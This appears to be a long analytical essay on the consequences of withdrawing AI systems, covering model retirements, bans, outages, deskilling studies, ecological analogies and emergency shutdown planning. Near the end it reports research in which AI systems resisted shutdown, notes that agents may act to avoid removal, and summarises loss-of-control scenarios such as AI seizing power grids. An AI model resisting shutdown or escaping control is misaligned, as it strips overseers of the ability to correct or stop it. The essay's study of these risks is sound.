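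Businesses were better protected. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the retired models stayed available through the company's API, which other firms' software uses to reach them. A company whose product ran on GPT-4o therefore did not lose access to the model that day.

These removals replaced one model with a newer one that did much the same work. The broken workflows show that people who have adapted to the old model can still find the newer one an imperfect substitute. Turnover is also fast. In early 2026 OpenAI cited GPT-5.1 as one of the improvements that made retiring GPT-4o practical, then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March. The reports describe distress and inconvenience among users, but nobody seems to have measured lost work or any effect on people who did not use the model.

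### Government orders against Anthropic's models

The US government interrupted the use of models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in two separate ways in 2026.

In February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop some limits on military uses of its models. He gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government considers a security threat.

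The order did not lead to a clear-cut withdrawal. On 28 August, as the six months were ending, a federal district judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that a week later the Pentagon's Emil Michael said Anthropic was still designated a risk, although the commerce secretary had suggested that the company and Trump were "in tune". Agencies could nevertheless buy Claude for $1 per user until 31 October, according to Will's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026).

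The other interruption was faster and affected customers outside the government. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 13 June that the company would disable both models for all customers. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had given permission to reactivate them. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026) says the ban lasted weeks.

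Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, four days before that first report. Few organisations could have rebuilt their work around it by then, so its absence is a poor guide to what would happen if a model people had used for years disappeared.

The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and helps protect government systems, is a more worrying example. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported on 23 June that parts of the agency could no longer use Mythos 5, a model focused on cybersecurity. Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, was then warning that advanced AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and defence against them. If losing access meant the agency found fewer software flaws, the harm would fall on people who use that software and have never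 used Mythos 5. Nobody has published evidence that this happened, and the agency's secrecy makes it unlikely that anyone outside could check.

### Waymo's cars leave the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard because they kept entering construction zones. Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere the same day. Neither the company nor the regulator reported any collision or injury from these incidents.

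The pause stopped freeway rides but left the rest of Waymo's service running. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In mid-November its cars were still providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and it kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. This was the second pause of the year (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Similar incidents in May had stopped freeway rides until late July, and Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem.

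Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. By that figure, human drivers have about 5.6 times as many such crashes per mile, which suggests that the pause could hurt people by sending riders back to human drivers. The 82 per cent figure alone is not enough to calculate the size of that effect.

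A simple formula shows what is missing:

extra injury crashes = a × h × m

Here m is the number of freeway miles that move from Waymo to human drivers, h is the number of injury crashes human drivers have per freeway mile, and a is the share of those crashes that Waymo would have avoided. As an invented example, suppose riders lose two million freeway miles, half of those miles move to human drivers, and human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles. The pause then causes 0.82 extra injury crashes if a is 0.82, and 0.4 if a is only 0.4 on freeways.

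The published figure does not give the value of *a* for freeways because it averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles. Most of those miles were probably on city streets, since the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. Human drivers also have fewer injury crashes per mile on freeways than on streets, so Waymo has fewer to prevent there.

The effect also depends on how riders travel instead. Someone who takes a Waymo along city streets is still in a driverless car. If streets were three times as dangerous per mile as freeways, and Waymo's advantage were 82 per cent on both, that rider would face about 54 per cent of the risk per mile of a human-driven freeway trip. The street route could be safer even if it were longer. Other riders might take a train, stay at home or hire a professional driver, who may crash less often than the drivers in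 Waymo's comparison.

Bryan Reimer, an MIT research scientist who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly. A total that includes miles driven by older versions may therefore not describe the current cars. Waymo produced the figure itself, though the sample is large and the reported difference would be hard to explain by chance.

A crash count also leaves out the danger that the regulator acted on. A car that enters a construction site without hitting anyone isn't counted, even though it put workers at risk. Cars that share software can also share a flaw, as the three that entered the same closure apparently did, so restricting the whole fleet made sense even if the cars are safer than human drivers on average.

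The pause could therefore have affected people who never ride in a Waymo, by protecting road workers and by exposing other road users to more human drivers. Neither effect has been measured, and a change of one or two crashes across five large cities would be almost impossible to detect.

### Outages and a national ban

The best measurements come from ChatGPT outages in 2023, when it was less than a year old. Outages are useful to researchers because users do not choose when they happen. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight major outages between February and August of that year. During them, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6 per cent below average, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng works.

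The drop in trading volume suggests that many investors were already using ChatGPT to decide on trades. Lower volume for a few hours is not clearly harmful, since traders can resume when the service returns. But Cheng and colleagues also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run, so a lasting withdrawal could leave even investors who never used ChatGPT with less informative prices.

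A longer withdrawal took place in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate during the ban. The effect was stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted work, which suggests that losing the tool was the cause.

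The effects also reached the market. Share prices reacted more strongly when companies announced their earnings, as they would if analysts had told investors less beforehand. The gap between what buyers offered and what sellers asked for a share also widened. Anyone trading those shares pays that gap, including people who had never used ChatGPT. Among these cases, this is the clearest evidence of harm passing from the users of an AI system to others. The market was less efficient during the ban, but nothing suggests that the harm grew or outlasted it.

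By contrast, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian software developers' output in the short period they studied, according to *Beyond Code* (2025). They compared activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, before and during the ban. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced developers did more and better work without ChatGPT, and suggests that the early version may have been holding them back.

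Some Italians probably got around the block with software that hid their location, so both studies may understate the effect of a complete withdrawal. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than today's, and people had used them for only a few months. Four weeks without ChatGPT in 2026 would probably disrupt more work, but no comparable study shows how much more.

| What was withdrawn | Kind of system | How long | What people used instead | Harm beyond direct users |
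|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, eight outages in 2023 | Tool | Short outages | Their own work, or waiting | Possible, but trading may only have been delayed |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Tool | About four weeks | Their own work, or ways round the block | Yes, higher costs of trading shares |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | Tool | About a day | GPT-5 | None measured |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Mainly tools | Under three weeks | Other models | None measured |
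| Waymo freeway rides, November 2026 | Autonomous | Still paused on 18 November | Street routes, human drivers, other transport | None measured |

### What people do without the tool

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much they depend on it. Microsoft's 2024 survey found that three-quarters of knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information, used language models at work, but some of them could have stopped the next day with little trouble. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested dependence more directly in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* by asking ten heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days.

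The participants recorded each moment when they wanted to use one, and gave interviews afterwards. They underestimated how long tasks would take. Some worked overtime, some postponed jobs until the study ended, and others accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. One participant said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

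There were also gains. Participants felt they understood their work better and that it was more their own. Some turned to colleagues or friends for help and found them more useful than the AI.

Oh and colleagues selected people who used these tools heavily and depended on them, and six of the ten were students. The study therefore shows what dependence can look like but doesn't measure how common it is. Participants also knew that the tools would return on the fifth day, so they could easily put off difficult work. If the withdrawal had been permanent, they would have had to do that work or find someone else to do it.

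Using an AI system can weaken workers' ability to manage without it, but it can also strengthen that ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of call-centre staff who used an AI assistant. When the assistant failed, these staff still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

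### The colonoscopy studies

The most discussed evidence of declining skills comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems that mark suspicious growths on the screen have raised this rate in randomised trials.

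Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI once they were using it regularly. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 and from then on used it or not depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with and without it. The team compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after.

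The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Budzyń's team suggested that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and become less attentive without it.

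There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that a heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors' habits might have changed.

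In the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) pointed out that the study had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. Zhou also thought that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after statistical adjustment. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it.

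The study's own figures give another reason for caution. After the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when using it and 22.4 per cent when not, compared with 28.4 per cent before it arrived. If doctors had only become worse at working without the AI, the assisted rate should have been at least as high as the old one. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower both rates, and the comparison makes such explanations more plausible. It does not rule out an effect on skill, because doctors might also have become less attentive even when the AI was on.

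The drop also seems to have been in the less dangerous growths. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before the AI arrived and 0.063 afterwards, and they found six cancers before and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to show that patients were unaffected.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, ran a study much closer to a real withdrawal. Yuichi Mori was on both teams. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the team took it away. The team measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

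| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI was removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients.

Pedersen's team suggests that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. On this view, the Polish study resembles an outage, when people suddenly lose the help they normally have, and the Norwegian study resembles a permanent withdrawal, after which people can recover their old habits.

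That is plausible, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors has a 95 per cent confidence interval that includes a fall in the odds of detection to 0.76 of the original. That would lower the detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large a drop as the Polish one. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which doctors miss most easily. Some inexperienced doctors contributed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, and they had over a year more experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

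*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing. It concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting such effects are. A much clearer answer would come from a trial that randomly assigned doctors to use AI for a year or continue without it, then tested both groups without AI.

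### What short experiments show

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients and workloads, but they last only minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people online a series of fraction problems. About half of the participants had an AI assistant that could supply the answers. The team then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

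In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of the final problems, and those who had never had it solved 74 per cent. The assistant group also skipped more problems, 20 per cent against 11. But the team had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers, so the comparison probably overstated the harm.

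The second experiment tested everyone before the assistant appeared, which removed this flaw. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71 against 77 per cent). It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people with no assistant. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, produced a similar loss of performance.

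These results mainly reflect missed practice. People who did the problems themselves had about a dozen chances to improve, while people who copied answers had fewer. An experienced worker who delegates a familiar task already has the skill and may keep it for a long time. Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in high-school mathematics. Students did better in practice with unrestricted AI but later did worse without it, and a version designed to tutor them largely avoided the harm.

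In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave participants logic puzzles and varied the cost of requesting help. Participants requested more help when it cost less. Those who had requested help did worse after it was withdrawn, and predictions based on their assisted work overestimated how well they would do alone. An employer who judges staff by what they produce with AI could likewise overestimate how well they would work during an outage.

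*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several of these experiments and cautions that they do not by themselves establish lasting loss of skill. But they do make it reasonable to test people without AI occasionally, especially those who are supposed to take over when it fails.

### If employers stop training beginners

The number of people who can do a job without AI can also fall without anyone losing a skill, if employers stop training newcomers because AI does the beginners' work. Existing staff could still manage without AI, but fewer people would be ready to replace them when they retire.

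A fall in white-collar hiring would be only a possible sign that fewer people are learning the skills needed if AI were withdrawn. Employers also hire less when interest rates rise or when they have recently hired many people, and the missing jobs might not have taught those skills. The number of beginners each profession still trains, and how much of their training they do without AI, would be better evidence.

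## Whether withdrawing autonomous AI could cause similar cascades

If fewer people each year learn to do a job without AI, an organisation can lose that ability and not notice until the AI stops. Removals of invasive species have gone wrong in a similar way when nobody knew what the invader had been eating or sheltering. But ecologists can draw on more than a thousand removals, while the record for AI consists of a few outages, bans and replacements. Most of these involved tools that answered questions rather than autonomous AI, which carries out tasks without a person approving each step. The argument that withdrawing autonomous AI could cause cascades therefore rests mainly on analogy.

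### Who has compared AI with an invader

Several writers have likened AI to an invasive species, usually to describe its arrival. Lemke and Miller (2014), in *On robots as genetically modified invasive species*, argued that robots entering society in large numbers resemble an invader entering an ecosystem in many ways, and urged caution about introducing many quickly. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes dangerous AI agents as "selfish or an invasive species", in contrast to the older picture of one dangerous AI in a laboratory's server room. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, used population and ecosystem models to derive three indicators of risk from AI.

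In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned about future AI systems that could evolve as living things do. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports that they compared such systems to bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. An imperfect attempt to stop the systems reproducing would favour those best at escaping. Müller told HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, that evolving AI would be particularly hard to control.

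If they are right, a half-finished withdrawal could leave the most resistant copies behind. But the philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that researchers have confined evolving systems of this kind to sandboxes, which are closed test environments. The commercial models companies rent out today do not reproduce, so a few survivors could not rebuild their numbers the way the last goats on Santiago would have.

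Bill Hilf, a former technology executive who chairs both the AI research institute Ai2 and the conservation group American Prairie, came closest to the subject of removal in a 2026 essay for GeekWire. He retells the story of the sea otters and warns against removing a layer before finding out what it supports. By that layer he means the staff who supplied judgement and restraint and are now being replaced by AI, so the removal he describes comes from AI's arrival, not its withdrawal. He also compares AI to an invader because it enters an organisation through small deployments that are each easy to defend.

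None of these writers extends the analogy to removing an AI system that others have already adjusted to, but the mapping below does. It can suggest where to look for damage, but it can't show that damage would happen.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn, without drawing on ecology, that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet have no workable way to carry on afterwards. In their account, whether people could reverse the delegation in practice depends on whether they can find the right process, see what it does and isolate it, whether they have the authority to act, how far important functions rely on it, and whether an independent fallback exists. The paper gives no measurements for these factors, so the list helps with deciding what to check but can't predict how disruptive a shutdown would be.

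### Withdrawing a system that holds attacks down

Some AI systems limit harmful activity much as predators limit their prey, by blocking fraudulent payments, filtering spam or detecting break-ins to computer networks. Withdrawing one could let that activity increase, as rabbit numbers did after cats were removed from Macquarie Island.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month and the system blocks 900, so 100 succeed. If nothing replaces the system, all 1,000 succeed, a tenfold increase without any extra attempts. If the criminals then spent their gains on doubling their attempts, 2,000 would succeed, and this further increase would be the equivalent of prey release. A substitute that blocked 80 per cent would let through 200 at first and 400 after the doubling. In this example, a decent substitute matters more than how the attackers respond.

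Damage can spread this way only if the AI system is what limits the attacks. Other defences might stop most of the same attempts, just as the virus on Macquarie probably accounted for much of the scarcity of rabbits. The attackers must also be able to expand faster than defenders can find a replacement. A gang short of skilled people may carry on at its old rate after the AI is withdrawn. The harm must also reach others, for example when thieves use passwords stolen from one firm to break into its customers' systems.

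A government order could make this more likely because lawful customers would lose the model, while criminals could keep using a stolen copy or a model that anyone can download. Withdrawing a model that attackers relied on more than defenders did might instead reduce attacks.

Some of the protection would also outlast the system. Cats stop controlling rabbits when they die, but a software flaw that an AI system found and engineers repaired stays repaired. Withdrawing an AI system that searches for flaws would therefore do damage slowly, as programmers wrote new code with new flaws. Withdrawing a filter that checks each payment as it happens would leave a gap immediately.

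No published case shows attacks rising after a defensive AI system was withdrawn. Parts of the National Security Agency lost a cybersecurity model in June 2026, but nobody outside the agency can tell what followed. A failure of ordinary security software in July 2024 is better documented. Hilf recalls that one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million machines, disrupted airlines, hospitals, emergency call centres and banks, and caused losses of $5.4 billion. Trouble with a defensive product can therefore reach people who never bought it. But the losses came from the crashes, not from attacks the software had been blocking, so the case is closer to the poisoning of skuas by rabbit bait than to a boom in rabbits.

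### Withdrawing a model that many firms run on

A firm whose product runs on one AI model depends on that model as the Santa Cruz eagles depended on piglets. When hunters removed the pigs, the last pair of eagles ate more foxes. Firms that lost their model would similarly turn to a rival model, whose existing customers could suffer if there were not enough computing capacity for everyone.

If the withdrawn supplier handled a share s of all the work, its rivals need enough spare capacity to increase their output by a fraction s/(1 − s).

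| Withdrawn supplier's share of the work (%) | Increase in output its rivals would need (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 |
| 25 | 33 |
| 40 | 67 |
| 50 | 100 |

Whether the damage from withdrawing an AI model spreads to firms that never used it depends on how the remaining suppliers ration their capacity. Suppose the model did 40 per cent of the work and its rivals can expand by only 20 per cent. They can then handle 72 per cent of the original total. If they cut every customer's work by the same proportion, everyone gets 28 per cent less. If they serve their existing customers first, those customers lose nothing, but 70 per cent of the displaced work goes undone.

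The real shortage could be smaller. Many uses of AI can wait, and customers could move simple tasks to models that need less computing. Removing pigs also removes the food they provided, whereas a company that withdraws a model still has its data centres and could rent them to rivals. If an order closed the data centres too, rivals could not use that capacity.

Shared dependence makes the problem harder to see. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes building applications in many fields on a few foundation models (large general-purpose models) as particularly vulnerable to cascading effects. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses "single point of failure" for a part whose failure disrupts a whole system. A firm may believe it has avoided one by using three AI agents, but Hilf notes that three agents running on the same model are a single dependency. If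 three independent suppliers were each unavailable 1 per cent of the time, all three would be down together about one hour in a million. If they all relied on one model that was unavailable 1 per cent of the time, they would be down together one hour in a hundred.

These arguments concern how the networks are built, and the withdrawals so far have not tested them. When Fable 5 was suspended, it was too new for many firms to depend on it. Italy's ChatGPT ban harmed outsiders, but there was no sign that the harm spread further.

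A smaller rival might also do more harm than the model it replaced, as rats sometimes do when only the cats are removed. Some people who lost GPT-4o tried to build their own versions, which might lack the safeguards of a model run by a large company. As with removing cats, withdrawing a model would be a mistake only if its replacements did more harm in total than it had.

### Withdrawing a system that work has grown around

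The rails of San Francisco Bay nested in hybrid cordgrass after it had replaced much of the native marsh. An organisation can similarly rearrange its forms, shifts and job descriptions around an AI system and let the old arrangements disappear. The damage from withdrawing the system would then depend on how quickly the organisation could rebuild them.

Rebuilding human skills can become slower even before AI has taken over the work, as if a native marsh began to shrink before the invader arrived. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to acquire it. This makes the machines more necessary, which further discourages people from investing in the skill.

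A hypothetical profession shows how long the gap could last. It has 300 members, and each year ten retire and ten newly trained people replace them. It then stops training because AI does the beginners' work. Ten years later it has 200 members, although nobody has lost a job or a skill. If the AI system is then withdrawn and the profession trains 20 people a year, twice the old rate, it gains only ten members a year after retirements. Getting back to 300 takes another ten years, plus the time needed to train the first recruits. More funding can shorten the recovery only if enough experienced people remain to teach.

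Such a shortage would spread only if other people needed the work every day and no other profession or product could do it. A backlog in a hospital's diagnostic service would hold up surgeons, wards and patients, while one in a marketing department would mostly affect that department. The shortage could also prolong itself if staff had come to use the same AI system for planning and programming, because they would have to rebuild the old procedures without their usual tools. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar loop in infrastructure, where a communications failure delays its own repair.

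The evidence here is a little better than the evidence for attacks or overloaded rivals, because the Italian analysts' and Korean volunteers' work suffered when they went without language models. But no study follows an organisation that had built its staffing around autonomous AI and then lost access to it.

### How software differs from animals

Restoring a withdrawn AI system can be quick, as it was with GPT-4o. Developers can also store a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that they can run it again later. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists.

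Restoring a stored model, however, still requires computers and engineers, and the company also needs permission if a court or regulator ordered the withdrawal. Even a quick restoration may not end the disruption. CrowdStrike reversed its faulty update in 78 minutes, but its customers took days to recover. The commitment therefore does more to prevent a model's permanent loss, which matters to researchers and people attached to it, than to limit disruption in the first week without it.

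Replacements also arrive faster for AI systems than for species. A native bird may have to cross an ocean to fill a removed species' role, while a customer who has prepared for a withdrawal can switch to another company's model within days. The new model will not behave identically, as users found when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. That may be a nuisance in a chat, but a customer whose agent places orders or changes records by itself would need to test every step again before trusting it.

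Other differences make AI withdrawals more dangerous. The sea kept Macquarie Island's rabbits from spreading elsewhere, but a company or government can withdraw a model from every customer on the same day. That leaves no unaffected place that could send staff or supplies or serve as a comparison.

Suppliers also have little financial reason to make leaving easy, because customers who can't easily leave will accept higher prices. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies also have an incentive to oppose some regulation for the sake of future profits. Invasive animals have had human allies too, like the Galápagos protesters who threatened to release goats, but the goats' spread did not fund any lobbying. AI agents may also act to avoid removal themselves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites recent research in which AI systems resisted shutdown.

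Once a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't withdraw the model because it can't recall the copies, just as managers couldn't recall the tamarisk beetles. This protects users from losing the model suddenly, but it also means that nobody can remove the model if it turns out to be harmful.

### What an emergency shutdown would cost

Gruetzemacher considers the extreme case, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly. He sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 responses affect at most one data centre. Class 1 responses restrict important infrastructure, such as groups of data centres, parts of the internet or fleets of robots. Class 2 responses shut down widespread infrastructure, including power, and could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

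Most of the harm he describes in the two higher classes comes from the method of removal, not from losing the AI. The test that separates poisoning from cascades on islands also works here. If the AI system simply vanished, the electricity would stay on. A much smaller share of the harm would come from the AI's absence, and the size of that share would depend on how many services had no other way of running.

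*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a scenario that combines harm from AI with harm from withdrawing it. AI systems seize control of power grids, nations pull AI out of critical infrastructure, and public services then get worse, which adds to unrest. The playbook estimates the damage in the trillions of dollars by pricing the electricity that people would go without if 5 to 15 per cent of demand in the United States and the European Union went unmet for three months. This estimate covers only the blackouts, and the scenario gives no separate figure for the cost of withdrawing the AI.

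*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes switching off AI systems as relatively straightforward as long as they run only in data centres. It also recommends circuit breakers (automatic halts, like the rules that stop share trading when prices fall too fast) for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, where AI could set off cascading failures. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping an AI system does not undo what other people and programs have already done with its output. A late shutdown can therefore prevent further damage but still leave a great deal to repair.

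Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker that leaves the AI disconnected if the breaker itself fails. That is right for a system that can do harm only by running, but less obviously right for one that dispatches ambulances or balances a power grid, where disconnection without a substitute is itself dangerous. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can bring them to a halt "in a safe state", and what counts as safe depends on who takes over the system's work.

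The same work quotes SB 1047, a California bill that came close to requiring developers to forecast cascades. Developers of the largest models would have had to build in the ability to shut a model down completely, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

Gruetzemacher's main recommendation is to prepare society for a shutdown, with reserves of food and medicine and backup power. He argues that leaders who know the harm will be manageable are more likely to order one when it is necessary. A much simplified calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that an AI system will cause a disaster if it keeps running, H the harm the disaster would do, and C the cost of shutting the system down. If shutdown would prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile when

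p > C/H

Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm (H) and withdrawing the system would do 20 (C). Leaders should then withdraw it once the chance of disaster reaches 20 per cent. If preparation cuts C to 5, they should act at 5 per cent. Leaders rarely have a reliable estimate of that chance, and nobody has tested whether preparation makes them more decisive. But each function that comes to depend on the system raises C, so leaders may fail to act on a growing danger because withdrawal has also become more harmful.

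### Will dependence outrun the alternatives?

Writers disagree about whether C will keep rising. Kulveit and colleagues think it will by default, although they write more about human influence in general than about shutdown. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this need weakens as AI replaces them. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and countries face the same pressure from other countries. The result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, without any AI system seizing power.

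They also expect remedies to become less effective over time, because limits on AI give up some of its value, and the more value is lost, the greater the reward for evading the limits. They list measures such as required human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect those that limit AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. For withdrawal, this means that many separate choices could gradually make it too disruptive to carry out before anyone had considered whether to do it.

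The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked because organisations had to change too. They expect people to remain in control during a similarly slow transition to AI, and favour making society more resilient over trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading. If adoption is that slow, there is time to build fallbacks and learn from small failures.

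So the disagreement is partly about speed, and the available figures don't settle it. Hilf cites a McKinsey survey in which 88 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one business function, up from 55 per cent two years earlier. That is fast for a new technology. But the survey counts an organisation that drafts advertisements with AI the same as one that runs its warehouses with it, so it doesn't show how hard AI would be to remove.

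Whether firms keep fallbacks also depends on whether competition rewards caution. Southwest Airlines largely escaped the failure of July 2024 because it didn't use CrowdStrike's software, which suggests that having fewer shared dependencies sometimes benefits a firm. But the benefit may not be large enough to justify the expense. Suppose a fallback costs a firm 1 per cent of its revenue every year, and without one it would lose 20 per cent of a year's revenue once in 30 years. The average loss is about 0.67 per cent a year, so the firm saves money by having no fallback. If the same failure costs its customers and neighbours as much again, the total is about 1.33 per cent a year, and the fallback is worth paying for overall, but still not for the firm alone. This supports Kulveit's worry about competition and suggests an ordinary remedy, a rule that makes every competitor pay for a fallback.

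Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse. In their scenario, society slides towards disaster with hardly any effective opposition. Historically, he argues, people have resisted, reinterpreted and fought over technologies. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

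The objection is partly fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that it would be hard to sustain because the pressures reinforce one another. For example, citizens who use the state to protect their incomes become more dependent on it just as it needs them less. Jedlička shows that the trajectory could change, but not that people would keep the practical ability to do without AI.

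His argument also implies that if opposition builds up for years and then wins suddenly, it could produce an abrupt ban, which would leave replacements the least time to grow. Fear could have a similar effect. Jedlička recalls the bank that fails because customers believe it will and take out their money. If firms believed that regulators were about to withdraw a model, they might all switch to its rivals at once and cause the shortage they feared.

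### Phasing out, fallbacks and exit plans

Conservation managers slow some removals so that a replacement can grow, and OpenAI gave its business customers similar time by keeping retired models available to their software. A phased withdrawal helps only if someone uses the time to train staff or test another system. It suits tools that are merely outdated, but it is a poor choice for a system that is doing serious harm, or for a defensive system if attackers could exploit its partial removal.

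Withdrawing a system from a few offices first would also provide comparative evidence, which ecologists often lacked. They could not compare Macquarie with a similar island that kept its cats but lost its virus. A bank could switch off an AI system in ten branches for three months, keep it in ten similar ones, and compare errors, delays and complaints. Such a trial would miss effects that appear only when every bank does the same thing at once.

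Before operators install a model in a critical system, Hilf would make them prove that the system still works without it, in a test like the stress tests regulators run on banks. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallbacks, retained expertise and practised transitions. A short drill can make an organisation look readier than it is, because staff can put off difficult work until the tools return, as some of the Korean volunteers did. A drill that lasts until the postponed work falls due would be more informative. The fallback also has to be independent of whatever caused the withdrawal, so a second AI agent running on the same model would not help.

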